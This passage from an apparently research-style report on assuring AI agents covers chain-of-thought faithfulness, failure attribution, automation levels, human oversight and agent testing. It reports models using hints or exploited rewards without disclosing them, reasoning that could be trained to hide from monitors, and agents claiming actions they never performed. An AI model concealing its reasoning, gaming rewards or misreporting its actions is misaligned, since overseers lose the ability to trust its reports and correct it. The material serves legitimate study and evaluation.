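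A network can also rely on the wrong cue. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan et al., 2019) describes a camera whose view includes a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network that copies the driver can learn to brake when the light is on and ignore pedestrians. It would score well on recorded drives but fail to brake on the road. An analyst could call this a failure of perception, because the network never learned to detect pedestrians, or a failure of decision, because it detected the light correctly and followed a bad rule. Both descriptions fit, but neither would lead the analyst to the obvious remedy of covering the light.

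Some networks produce readable intermediate results even though engineers train them as a whole. UniAD, which Hu and colleagues presented in *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (2023), produces a map and tracks of other vehicles as well as a route. An assessor can compare the map with the street. But the planner works mainly from internal numerical vectors rather than the map, so an accurate map does not guarantee that the planner has the same information.

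### Whether written reasoning reveals the decision

The stages seem easier to see in language models, because many of them write out their reasoning before they act. If that text recorded what produced the action, an assessor could read the model's understanding in it and check the decision separately.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested whether models' written reasoning mentions the hints that change their answers. It gave models a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint pointing to one of the options, and checked the reasoning of models that switched to that option. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes the six kinds of hint: somebody's opinion, the model's own supposed earlier answer, a visual pattern, an answer in the question's metadata, a leaked grading rule and an answer from unauthorised access. When a hint changed its answer,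 Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. A further experiment trained models in settings that rewarded exploiting a hint. The models learned to do this but disclosed it less than 2 per cent of the time.

The refund agent's log could be misleading in the same way. The agent might cite the shop's policy in its reasoning even though it changed its answer because the customer mentioned a lawyer.

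The percentages vary between studies, models and judging methods. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 described the influence of a cue 59 per cent of the time, against 7 per cent for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. Young tested the six hints on 12 open models and got 75 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 and between 40 and 90 per cent across the models. His hints were more explicit than Anthropic's, and his judging may have been more lenient. Two ways of judging the same 10,276 changed answers gave overall rates of 70 and 83 per cent.

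It also matters whether the assessor can see a model's reasoning or only its final answer. By a rough keyword count, acknowledgements of the hints appeared in the models' reasoning about 87 per cent of the time but in their final answers only 29 per cent of the time. For one OpenAI model, GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero.

A more basic objection is that a model can use a hint such as "the answer is A" without any written working, so its reasoning may omit the hint because the model had nothing to work out. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) likewise argues that requiring the reasoning to mention the hint is too strict a test, because an explanation can be incomplete without being false.

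METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, replaced the simple hints with 131 clues of varying difficulty. One gave the answer as the length of a sentence plus 4,002. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) examined 21,272 runs in which the model could not use the clue without written reasoning, and found only three in which the model plausibly neither showed its working nor mentioned the clue. A second model, which saw the reasoning but not the clue, correctly identified 99.3 per cent of the runs that used a clue and 96.2 per cent of those that did not.

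Those detection rates are good, but an assessor looking for rare behaviour would still get many false alarms, about 38 for each real case if one run in a thousand involved a hidden clue. METR also used an unnatural prompt to get the models to use the clues, which they usually ignored otherwise.

*CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (Dhoot, Hao and Roe, 2026) repeated the comparison on eleven newer models. All followed simple hints more often than chance would explain, often without disclosing it. GPT-5.5 did so most, with a rate of undisclosed following 38 percentage points above the baseline for simple hints, but only 5 points above it for hints that required calculation. For most other models, the second figure was close to zero.

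The models differed in which calculations they needed to write down. Most needed written working for long multiplication, but Claude Opus 4.8 was nearly as accurate without it. An assessor cannot assume that a result about one model applies to another. Dhoot and colleagues also found that the models often wrote out steps they could have done silently. This makes them easier to monitor today, but because the models do not need to write these steps, training that penalises revealing text could stop them from doing so.

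The refund agent's written reasoning is fairly good evidence of how it worked out a complicated refund, but poor evidence that the customer's tone had no effect.

### Locating the step that went wrong

If the stages of an agent's run were easy to distinguish, people and models should be able to point to the mistake that caused a failure. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tests this with a benchmark called Who&When, which contains 184 failed runs from 127 systems, each a team of agents with different roles, such as web surfer and orchestrator. Three experts labelled the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive step, meaning the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. This took them 84 hours, and each was initially unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of the labels.

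GPT-4o then tried to reproduce the labels. Its best method for finding the agent was right 53.5 per cent of the time, compared with about 21 per cent for random guessing. Its best method for finding the step was right 14.2 per cent of the time, compared with about 12 per cent for random guessing.

Results have improved a great deal since. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) has a model draw a graph of which steps used the results of earlier steps, trace suspicious steps through it and then choose the decisive one. The paper also tests the method on Who&When Pro, a larger benchmark whose 12,326 runs, according to *CatchBench* (2026), contain errors that researchers inserted. *FALAT* (2026), which also searches through dependencies, reports results for short and long runs separately.

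| Method | Failed runs | Source of labels | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, best of three methods | 184 from Who&When | Three experts | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| *FALAT*, short runs | 126 from Who&When | The same experts | 68.0% | 46.0% |
| *FALAT*, long runs | 58 from Who&When | The same experts | 73.0% | 29.1% |
| Deng and colleagues | 184 from Who&When | The same experts | 72.3% | 52.7% |
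| Deng and colleagues | 300 from Who&When Pro (89 for the agent) | Inserted errors | 85.4% | 80.3% |

The scores in the last row may be higher partly because the errors were inserted and could stand out more than natural ones. Long runs remain difficult even for strong models. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 5 directly about long runs from Who&When. It named the right agent 82 per cent of the time and the right step 36 per cent.

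A method that finds the step where an error occurred may still fail to identify the stage responsible. On the 300 runs, Deng and colleagues' method found the right step 80 per cent of the time but named the right kind of error, such as a hallucination or a badly formed tool call, only 41 per cent of the time.

Several groups have sorted errors by function. Kunlun Zhu and colleagues (2025) built AgentErrorBench from 200 expert-annotated failed runs and divided the errors among memory, reflection, planning, action and the surrounding system. They reported that their method found the faulty step with 17 per cent higher accuracy than the best alternative. *Exploring Autonomous Agents* (2025) describes 104 failures that annotators sorted into planning, execution and response generation. Its planning errors include plausible plans that were beyond the ability of the agents carrying them out. A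 more capable agent could have made the same plan succeed, so an assessor could just as well count those failures as execution errors.

Failures with the same name may have very different causes. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had Claude trace 95 failed runs, most of them from Who&When, back to the first error that mattered. In 44 runs an agent had verified something incorrectly, but these failures had started in five different ways, including invented facts, misread observations and garbled instructions from another agent. No person checked these classifications, so the exact counts are uncertain.

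### How good the labels are

The accuracy of all scores on Who&When depends on the experts' labels being right. Wang and colleagues searched the original logs and found that 26 of the 58 long runs had crashed when a content filter blocked a request from the orchestrator. In 25 of them, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. In 21 of those 25, the experts had blamed an agent other than the orchestrator. That agent may well have made an earlier mistake, but if the crash would have happened anyway, correcting the mistake would not have saved the run, and the label is wrong by the benchmark's definition.

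Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, tested whether labels of an agent's first mistake match the step where its chance of success falls most. They took 47 failed runs of a coding agent, restored the computer to its exact state at various steps, and let the agent continue from each one many times. They used the proportion of continuations that succeeded as the agent's chance of success at that step. They then asked four OpenAI models to mark the first mistake in each run. Only 7 of the 162 labels matched the step with the largest fall, and at two thirds of the labelled steps the chance of success did not fall at all. A human annotator who examined 30 of the runs did little better, with 2 of 23 labels matching the largest fall.

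The other labels could still be correct despite these figures, because the experiment measures how much a step lowers the agent's chance of success, not how much correcting that step would raise it. Suppose that an agent misdiagnoses the fault at a certain step nine times in ten, and that it always fails when it does so and always succeeds otherwise. Its chance of success just before that step is 10 per cent, so a misdiagnosis lowers it by only 10 points, but correcting the misdiagnosis would raise it to 100 per cent. A label on that step would be useful to somebody who wants to improve the agent, despite the small measured fall.

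However, restarting at a model's label slightly lowered the expected success rate, while restarting at the point that the measurements indicated raised it from 44 to 57 per cent. The measurements took an average of 331 continuations per run and required a computer that the researchers could restore exactly, which is impossible with a physical setting such as a street in San Francisco.

### Testing functions from outside

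The stages may be useful even if nobody can find them inside the system. An assessor can test them as functions at the system's interfaces, where information such as a camera image or a customer's message enters, and a tool call or a steering command leaves. For example, she can show a car the same street with and without a pedestrian. If the car brakes only when the pedestrian is there, it has distinguished the two scenes, and she does not need to know which layer was responsible.

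Logs extend this approach to systems in use. IMDA wants them to cover an agent's actions, decisions and interactions across all its components. Al-Refai and colleagues ask for logs that reveal tampering and for a record of which version of each policy was in force. They also distinguish explanations that somebody can test from those that only rationalise an outcome. For example, somebody can test the explanation "The agent refused because the shop had not delivered the order" by changing the delivery status, running the conversation again and checking whether the agent still refuses.

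This answers much of Brooks's objection and is often enough to prevent harm. A payment limit works whether the model misread the request or chose badly. But an assessor can only test at interfaces that exist. NVIDIA's network had no interface between the image and the steering command, so an assessor could not have applied a requirement such as York's, that the world model contain any person within 24 metres.

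Testing takes many more trials without that interface. Suppose that 100 combinations of light and weather affect only whether a car recognises people, and 100 traffic situations affect only what it should do about them. With a readable world model in between, an assessor can test the two separately in 200 trials. Without one, she has to cover 10,000 combinations, because the car might brake correctly for a cyclist at noon and incorrectly for the same cyclist at dusk.

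External tests can also fail to reveal that a system took the correct action for the wrong reason. The network that brakes when the dashboard light comes on passes every test in which a human driver is also braking. To catch the error, a tester has to vary the light and the pedestrian separately, and an engineer who already suspects the light is more likely to think of doing that.

A log also cannot establish why an agent acted as it did on one occasion. Suppose the shop wants to know whether a customer's threat to call a lawyer produced a refund. It could run similar conversations with and without the threat, and might find that the agent pays in 90 per cent of the first group and 15 per cent of the second. The threat clearly affects the agent's decisions, whether or not it appears in the agent's reasoning. If threats never make the agent less likely to pay, about five in six of the refunds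 that follow a threat would not have happened without it. The shop still could not tell whether the disputed refund was one of them.

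## Dividing the stages between people and machines

A shop that cannot be sure why its agent pays refunds can have an employee approve each one. The employee then does part of the deciding stage, and software does the rest of the loop. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) can be used to describe such arrangements. It divides work into acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. These stages are close to York's sensing, understanding, deciding and acting, but in the 2000 model the designer sets a separate level of automation for each.

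For decisions and actions, they used a ten-level scale that Sheridan and William Verplank had devised in 1978:

1. The computer offers no help.
2. It offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto the action.
7. It acts, then informs the person.
8. It acts and informs the person only if asked.
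9. It acts and informs the person only if it decides to.
10. It acts and ignores the person.

The shop's employee works at level 5. The other stages need their own levels because level 5 doesn't specify who looked up the order or judged the customer's photograph of a broken bottle. At a moderate level of acquisition, a display might highlight the information that the software rates as important, and the operator can ignore the highlighting. At a higher level, the display might hide everything else, so the operator has no chance to notice it.

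Parasuraman and his co-authors wanted designers to choose levels of automation mainly by their effect on people, including workload, complacency and loss of skill, and then by reliability and the consequences of errors. For air traffic control, they recommended high automation of the two information stages but low automation of risky decisions.

The scheme describes a division of work better than it predicts how well that division will perform. In a reply to fellow human-factors researcher David Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree that such models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. They want research to move from constrained, artificial tasks to the problems that designers of real systems face.

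### Levels for aircraft, cars and ships

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses much the same stages. The table simplifies the levels in its 2024 concept paper on machine learning.

| EASA level | What the AI does | The person's authority |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Helps to acquire and analyse information | Full |
| 1B | Helps to decide | Full |
| 2A | Decides and acts as the person directs | Full |
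| 2B | Decides and acts under supervision | Partial |
| 3A | Decides and acts with safeguards | Limited, after an alert |
| 3B | Decides and acts without supervision | None |

In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI at levels 1 and 2, and took comments until February 2026. The levels are defined as if automation follows the order of the loop, from information to action, so a system that makes its own decisions using information collected by people would be hard to place. Level 1A also covers everything from a tidier display to a program that determines which aircraft a controller sees, although the program could do far more harm.

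SAE J3016, the usual standard for levels of driving automation, departs further from the four stages. Its 2021 edition defines six levels, from 0 to 5, by who performs the driving task, who takes over when something goes wrong, and where the system can operate. At level 2, the system steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road. At level 3, the system also monitors the road, but a person must be ready to take over when asked. At level 4, it can reach a safe state by itself within its operating domain, and at level 5 it can drive wherever a person could.

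J3016 treats detecting an object and responding to it as one item. A car that detects pedestrians and sounds a warning, but leaves all the braking and steering to the driver, is therefore at level 0, the same level as a car with no electronics. Parasuraman's scheme would rate the car with the warning high for information and low for action. The difference matters to an assessor because a driver used to the warnings may look less carefully.

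At level 3, the person's reaction time is part of the safety argument. In *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments*, Preston, Sujan and Habli (2025) describe a project that trained a neural network to predict how, and how quickly, drivers would take over. At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), a driver who needs eight seconds to put down a book and understand the traffic travels 240 metres before she can respond.

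Shipping has moved from rating whole ships to rating functions. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, used to recognise four degrees of autonomy, which Haynes Boone's *Slow steaming to a mandatory international MASS Code* lists:

- a crewed ship with automated processes and decision support
- a remotely controlled ship with seafarers on board
- a remotely controlled ship without them
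- a fully autonomous ship.

This sequence mixes who controls the ship with who is aboard, so it has no obvious place for a ship that steers itself while a crew looks after the engines.

In May 2026, the International Maritime Organization (IMO) adopted a safety code for autonomous and remotely operated cargo ships. The code applies to individual functions, even when a crew performs the others, according to DNV's *IMO MSC 111* (2026). DNV's own class guideline divides navigation more finely, into detecting a condition, analysing it, planning an action and controlling the action. These steps are nearly the same as Parasuraman's four stages.

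The code took effect on 1 July 2026, but countries need not apply it. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no* (2026) schedules a mandatory version for adoption by July 2030 and entry into force on 1 January 2032. DNV says the committee may have to revisit these dates.

Under the code, a human master remains responsible for the ship and must be able to intervene, though not necessarily from on board. Working from a late draft, Friedman (2026), in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, sees a contradiction between this oversight and the definition of an autonomous ship as one that operates without human assistance. The two are compatible if the definition describes what the equipment can do and the oversight rule describes what people must be able to do.

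Friedman's doubt is more serious if a safety case depends on the master's intervention. A ship travelling at 12 knots covers about 370 metres a minute. If a master ashore needs three minutes to understand an alarm, the ship travels more than a kilometre in that time, and the safety case needs evidence that the master can still intervene soon enough.

### Automation, autonomy and authority

The ships that the code calls autonomous might not be autonomous under ISO/IEC's standard on AI terminology. The standard reserves the word for a system that can modify its intended domain of use or its goal without external intervention, control or oversight. A system subject to such intervention, control or oversight is "heteronomous". A ship that crosses an ocean by itself to a port its owner chose is automated, but it isn't autonomous unless it can also change its goal or intended domain of use on its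 own.

Few people use the word this way, but the definition matters for assurance because a system that can change its own use or environment can move outside the scope of its safety case without anyone deciding that it should.

IMDA uses "autonomy" in the more usual sense, to mean the degree to which an agent can decide how to act toward a goal. This depends on the agent's instructions and on how much people are involved. The framework distinguishes autonomy from action-space, which it also calls "authority". An agent's action-space depends on which systems its tools can reach and whether it can change them or only read them.

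An agent's autonomy and the size of its action-space can vary independently. A payment program that follows a fixed script but can empty the company's account has little autonomy and a large action-space, while a research assistant that plans its own work but can only read public documents has a lot of autonomy and a small action-space. Agents that operate a computer through its screen and keyboard have an especially large action-space, because they can do almost anything a person could do at that computer.

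IMDA describes four degrees of human involvement:

- **Agent proposes, human operates.** A person reviews and approves every action.
- **Agent and human collaborate.** The agent needs approval at significant steps, such as writing to a database, and the person can take over at any time.
- **Agent operates, human approves.** The agent needs approval only at critical steps or failures, such as a payment above a set amount.
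- **Agent operates, human observes.** The agent needs no approval, though somebody may audit its actions afterwards.

These degrees mostly record how often a person approves something. They do not record what she knows when she approves it.

### Two companies' divisions of work

Dayos, a business software company, replaced its IT ticketing system with an agent that reads every internal request and either resolves it or passes it to a person. Before launch, the company scored each type of ticket by how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. According to IMDA, the scores produced three tiers.

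| Tier | Share of tickets | Examples | Division of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Password resets, access requests | The agent proposes a solution and the user who asked for help confirms it or objects |
| 2 | 30% | Failed connections between systems, changes to the chart of accounts | The agent investigates and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 3 | 10% | Security changes, production deployments | The agent does not carry these out |

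No engineer is involved in tier 1, but the user can check a password reset independently of the agent by logging in. The user is a poor check on access requests, because someone who receives access to too many files may have no reason to complain. Dayos regards every tier 1 action as reversible and has a reviewer audit a sample every two weeks. An administrator can withdraw access after such an audit, but this does not undo the disclosure if the user has already read a confidential file, such as a salary list.

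A tier 2 engineer has more expertise but may have less independent evidence, because the agent checks the logs, queries the connected systems, identifies the probable cause and writes the summary. Unless she opens the logs herself, she can judge whether the fix suits the diagnosis but not whether the diagnosis is right.

Tencent, a Chinese technology company, divides the work of its coding agent, CodeBuddy, by type of action. By default, the agent can read files without asking, but it needs approval to edit them, run shell commands (direct instructions to the computer) or make network requests. Approval to edit files expires at the end of the session, but approval for a shell command can be permanent for a project or for that command. Users can loosen these settings for a prototype or tighten them for a system that holds customers' data.

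Permanent approvals reduce interruptions but may cover more than the user intended. CodeBuddy therefore asks again if a command resembles an approved one but looks suspicious. In Tencent's example, a developer approves a command that fetches documentation, and a later version of the command also writes an unexpected file.

CodeBuddy also explains complicated commands in plain language. One example command backs up a database to a file with the day's date in its name. The explanation is correct that the original database will not change, but it omits that a second backup on the same day would overwrite the first. If the database became corrupted at noon, a user who relied on that explanation and approved an afternoon backup could lose the good copy from the morning. She could have found the problem by reading the command, but the explanation is meant for people who have trouble doing that.

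### Whether the last approval gives control

A person who approves an action can stop it, but to do this well she needs a way to discover that the action is wrong. If software collected the facts, interpreted them, chose the action and wrote the summary, she is like a guard that uses the same world model as the component it checks. She may catch a refund that breaks the policy according to the facts she is shown, but not one that looks valid because the software misread a photograph.

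Companies can place people earlier in the loop. At Bank of Singapore, agents extract figures from tax documents and draft memos on where clients' wealth came from. According to IMDA, people review the work both after the agents assess the financial documents and at the end, so they can correct a wrong income figure before the rest of the memo depends on it. Stability Solutions, which builds data infrastructure, puts people at the sensing stage. Its employees vet outsiders' messages before its public-facing agent receives them, partly to filter out attempts to manipulate the agent.

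Access to the original evidence helps only if people use it. IMDA defines automation bias as the tendency to over-trust an automated system, especially one that has performed reliably before. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that announced when something needed attention. When the aid missed an event, these students responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without an aid. When the aid gave a wrong recommendation, they followed it about 65 per cent of the time, even though the gauges were accurate and in full view.

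Experts are also vulnerable to automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Twelve of the suggestions were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
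| Extensive | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but the most experienced group contained only five people. The study also compared ratings made with right and wrong suggestions, so it does not show how well the radiologists would have rated those twelve mammograms unaided. Even so, the radiologists had the images in front of them, while many people who approve an agent's actions do not see the underlying evidence.

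### The strike on Minab

In the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from the software company Palantir, helped to strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, over-reliance on AI and warnings that were ignored. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

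Maven was reportedly running Anthropic's language model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, The Next Web reported that month.

Amodei's first statement could be true and still leave open whether anyone could have prevented the error. The reported causes belong to different parts of the loop. Outdated intelligence would have made the world model wrong, and a person who approved the target using the same intelligence could have followed every procedure and still not known about the school. If somebody ignored a warning, the information was available and the failure was in the decision. Over-reliance on AI could have contributed to either failure.

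An investigator would need to know who reviewed this target, when, for how long and with what evidence. The pace of the strikes does not show this. A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds, but many teams may have worked in parallel, and people may have examined some targets long before the war.

### Checking the reviewers

IMDA recommends that organisations audit human oversight and proposes two measurements. The first is the override rate, the proportion of an agent's actions that reviewers reject or modify. A low rate may mean that reviewers approve everything automatically. The second is review time, since very quick reviews may indicate fatigue or automation bias.

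Both are useful warnings, but the override rate is hard to interpret by itself. The table compares two hypothetical shops, each with an employee who reviews 1,000 proposed refunds.

| | Good agent, careful reviewer | Poor agent, careless reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refunds proposed | 10 | 50 |
| Wrong refunds she rejects | 9 | 10 |
| Correct refunds she rejects | 5 | 4 |
| Override rate | 1.4% | 1.4% |
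| Wrong refunds the shop pays | 1 | 40 |

The shops could tell the reviewers apart by secretly adding wrong proposals and making sure nobody pays them. Out of 50, the careful reviewer would catch about 45 and the careless one about 10. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by inserting images of weapons into X-ray pictures. The planted errors have to include the kinds that agents make, such as a plausible summary of a misread photograph, or the test will only show that reviewers can spot obvious mistakes.

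Review times are more useful when somebody has measured how long a proper check takes. If opening the order, looking at the photograph and comparing them with the policy takes at least 40 seconds, a reviewer who usually approves in six seconds is not doing a proper check. A long review is weaker evidence that the check was done, because the reviewer may have spent the time on something else.

IMDA also proposes training reviewers to recognise common failures, looking for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from their colleagues', and requiring a written reason before a high-risk approval. It recommends short requests that state the risks clearly instead of long logs. Short requests are easier to review, but they give the software more influence over what the reviewer sees. A link to the original photograph would reduce that influence without making the request much longer.

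IMDA suggests that the system refuse an action by default when no reviewer is available. This works for a refund, which can wait for a reviewer, but a ship in a busy channel needs a different default because doing nothing there can be dangerous.

Any of these measures may fail if the reviewer's job leaves no time for them. Preston and colleagues examined 22 projects from York's assurance programme and found that only one had applied a method for understanding the wider system of work. Researchers on that project observed and interviewed people to learn how an AI tool would fit into the tasks, organisation and physical surroundings of the Welsh ambulance service. A similar study of the shop might show that the employee who approves refunds also answers the telephone, and that her manager judges her by how quickly she clears the queue.

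## Judging trustworthiness stage by stage

An employee who approves refunds in six seconds evidently trusts the agent, but her trust may not be justified. Trust is people's attitude toward a system, while trustworthiness consists of the properties that would justify relying on it. ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness — Vocabulary* (2022) defines trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". A group at ISO/IEC JTC 1, the joint committee on information technology, based this definition on the common elements of existing material on the subject.

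"Verifiable" excludes an agent that behaves well but leaves no evidence of it. "Expectations" is harder to apply because they differ from person to person. The customer expects her money, the shop expects the agent to refuse invalid claims, and someone who has only dealt with bad chatbots may expect very little.

*GAUGE* (2026), a study of language models as judges of customer-service agents, separates the two ideas by using two kinds of judge. One rates a conversation as an ordinary customer would, from the visible messages alone. The other acts as a supervisor deciding whether to release the agent, and is instructed to give a low score to a polite agent that skipped authentication or changed the database without confirmation. An agent that politely refunds an impostor could therefore get a high score from the first judge and a low one from the second.

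### Lists of properties

The European Commission's AI High-Level Expert Group set out seven requirements in its *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (April 2019). The clause on trustworthiness in ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022) covers eight properties, and Al-Refai and colleagues use five "dimensions". A dash in the table means a list has no separate heading for the subject.

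| Subject | Expert Group | ISO/IEC | Al-Refai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe and dependable behaviour | Technical robustness and safety | Robustness, reliability, resilience | Safety and constraint satisfaction; robustness and reliability |
| Human control | Human agency and oversight | Controllability | – |
| Openness to inspection | Transparency | Transparency, explainability, predictability | Transparency and interpretability |
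| Protection of data and systems | Privacy and data governance | – | Privacy and security |
| Accountability | Accountability | – | Accountability and auditability |
| Fairness | Non-discrimination and fairness | Bias and fairness | – |
| Wider effects | Environmental and societal wellbeing | – | – |

Some of the gaps are less serious than they look, because Al-Refai and colleagues discuss human override under accountability, and ISO/IEC mention privacy and security elsewhere in the standard. The missing fairness heading is more serious. Al-Refai and colleagues wrote mainly about power grids, vehicles, computing centres and communication networks, and a refund agent could do well on all five of their dimensions while refusing one group of customers more often than another.

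The same term can have different meanings. *What is Trustworthiness characteristics matrix?*, a comparison of terms in ISO standards, lists two for accountability: being answerable to somebody for something, and being able to trace an action to whoever performed it. A complete log makes actions traceable but doesn't make anyone answerable for them.

### Connecting properties to stages

For each dimension, Al-Refai and colleagues ask which threat, hazard or failure matters, which mechanisms prevent, detect, limit or correct it, and what evidence there is that those mechanisms work.

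For the refund agent's security, the failure might be a message that imitates the shop's policy and causes the agent to pay. The mechanism might be a return tool that independently checks the order and the amount in the database. The evidence would be the proportion of attempted attacks that still produce a wrong refund. If a shop describes only the mechanism, it may be a good one that nobody has tested against attacks.

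The survey matches 16 mechanisms to its ten stages. Fifteen apply at validation but only three at communication, where the refund agent asks for the customer's consent. Five of the 16 are evaluation methods, which can reveal a failure but cannot stop one by themselves. One of these five, the evaluation of complete runs, is the only mechanism that covers all ten stages.

Al-Refai and colleagues also rate nine classes of agent design. These are four of them:

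| Design | Safety | Robustness | Transparency | Accountability | Privacy and security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct and similar agents | Low | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Models trained to reason before answering | Medium | High | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Teams of agents | Low | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Secure execution, which separates reasoning from permission to act | High | High | Medium | High | High |

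The ratings are the researchers' qualitative judgements. "Low" means the architecture has limited or mostly implicit support for a property, and "high" means its support is explicit and recurring. ReAct agents rate low on safety because they mostly rely on their tools and environment for constraints. They rate high on transparency because people can read their intermediate steps, although those steps can omit factors that influenced a decision.

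A product may be more or less safe than the rating for its class of designs suggests. For example, a ReAct agent may be quite safe if its return tool rejects every undelivered order, while a secure-execution design with a payment limit of a million dollars may not be. The ratings are more useful for deciding what to examine first, which for a ReAct agent is its tools.

### Tests for the refund agent

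IMDA recommends testing four things before an agent goes into use:

- task execution: whether the agent completes the task accurately
- policy compliance: whether it follows procedures and asks for human approval when it should
- tool calling: whether it calls the right tools in the right order, with the right inputs and permissions
- robustness: how it responds to errors and unusual cases.

IMDA suggests using exact automated checks for structured tool calls, and having people or language models evaluate free-text reasoning. Because an agent may behave differently each time, IMDA also wants tests to be run repeatedly, sometimes with slightly altered inputs.

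The table is a plan for applying this advice to the refund agent. The thresholds are invented, and the first test works only if the agent records each request on a form before acting.

| Stage | Test | Metric | Pass threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the request | Simulated customers use varied wording, and some change their minds | Forms that match what the customer wanted | At least 98% |
| Planning | The agent receives a correct form and order record, then proposes a solution | Proposals that the policy allows | At least 99% |
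| Tool use | Tools reply normally, return errors or time out | Conversations in which every call is correct | At least 99.5% |
| Action | The whole agent works on a copy of the shop's database, with some ineligible claims and some customers who never confirm | Wrong or unconfirmed refunds | None in 3,000 conversations |
| Logging | An assessor receives only the logs of 300 runs and reconstructs every change to the database | Changes reconstructed correctly | All |

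A shop could derive the action threshold from the losses it can accept. Suppose it handles 10,000 refund requests a month, the average refund is $50, and it is willing to lose $500 a month to mistakes. It can then tolerate ten wrong refunds a month, or one per 1,000 requests. As with the floor cleaner, about 3,000 trials without a failure would support that limit, if the trials resemble real conversations.

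The earlier thresholds are much looser. An agent that only just met them could misread 2 per cent of requests, plan badly for 1 per cent and make a wrong tool call in 0.5 per cent. If these errors never coincided and each led to a wrong refund, 35 requests in 1,000 would go wrong. The customer's confirmation and the checks in the return tool would have to catch 34 of them. The shop therefore cannot infer much about losses from a pass in the first three tests unless it also knows how well those safeguards work.

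Other properties need their own tests. Knovel Engineering, a consultancy, tested an internal agent at City Developments Limited, a Singapore property company, for data leaks. According to IMDA, Knovel's testers logged in through accounts with restricted access and asked increasingly indirect questions about data those accounts were not allowed to access, such as a hotel's quarterly revenue. They then compared the answers with those that authorised users received.

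Examining intermediate steps can also suggest a remedy. Google and several Singapore government bodies tested an agent that helps people apply for social assistance. It often included personal details the application did not need. Its logged reasoning indicated that it sometimes considered the details relevant and sometimes assumed it had to include everything it had received. The completed form would have shown the problem, but not these two possible explanations, which call for different instructions.

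### What separate scores reveal

Some tests still score only the result. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) includes an airline agent that handles refunds. Like τ-bench, the benchmark scores the agent on the final database and the facts it gave the customer. A language model also rates policy compliance, but that rating has a weight of zero.

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, showed how much such scoring can miss. They ran three models on the shop and airline tasks in τ-bench and checked the agents' actions and statements against the policy, the data and each other. The table shows the shop results.

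| Share of runs | GPT-5 | Kimi-K2-Thinking | Mistral-Large-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct result | 79% | 61% | 68% |
| Actions complied with policy | 91% | 73% | 50% |
| Statements about policy were accurate | 83% | 80% | 66% |
| Claims about actions matched the actions | 99% | 97% | 93% |
| Data given to the customer matched the records | 97% | 91% | 59% |
| Correct result without a violation | 58% | 27% | 16% |

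The last row also requires the agent to respect the customer's wishes and answer her questions. Mistral's model beats Kimi on results alone but falls behind when violations are taken into account. Across the shop and the airline, between 27 and 78 per cent of each model's apparent successes involved a violation. Newer models have overtaken all three, so the percentages are of little use for judging today's agents, but the method still applies.

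One recurring fault in GPT-5's airline runs was that the agent said it would carry out an action the customer had confirmed, but never called the tool. The fault occurred between two stages, so an assessor has to compare the agent's messages with its tool calls to find it. The promise could look fine on its own, and there was no faulty call to detect.

The scoring also has weaknesses. It treats a misquoted rule as severely as a forbidden refund, and GPT-5 judged the runs, including its own. Cao and colleagues examined the 131 airline successes that GPT-5 had flagged and confirmed about 94 per cent as real violations. This check does not measure how many violations GPT-5 missed. The number may be large. In *Claw-Eval* (2026), which scores completion, safety and robustness on 300 tasks, an ordinary model judge missed 44 per cent of the safety violations that a fuller examination of the runs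 detected.

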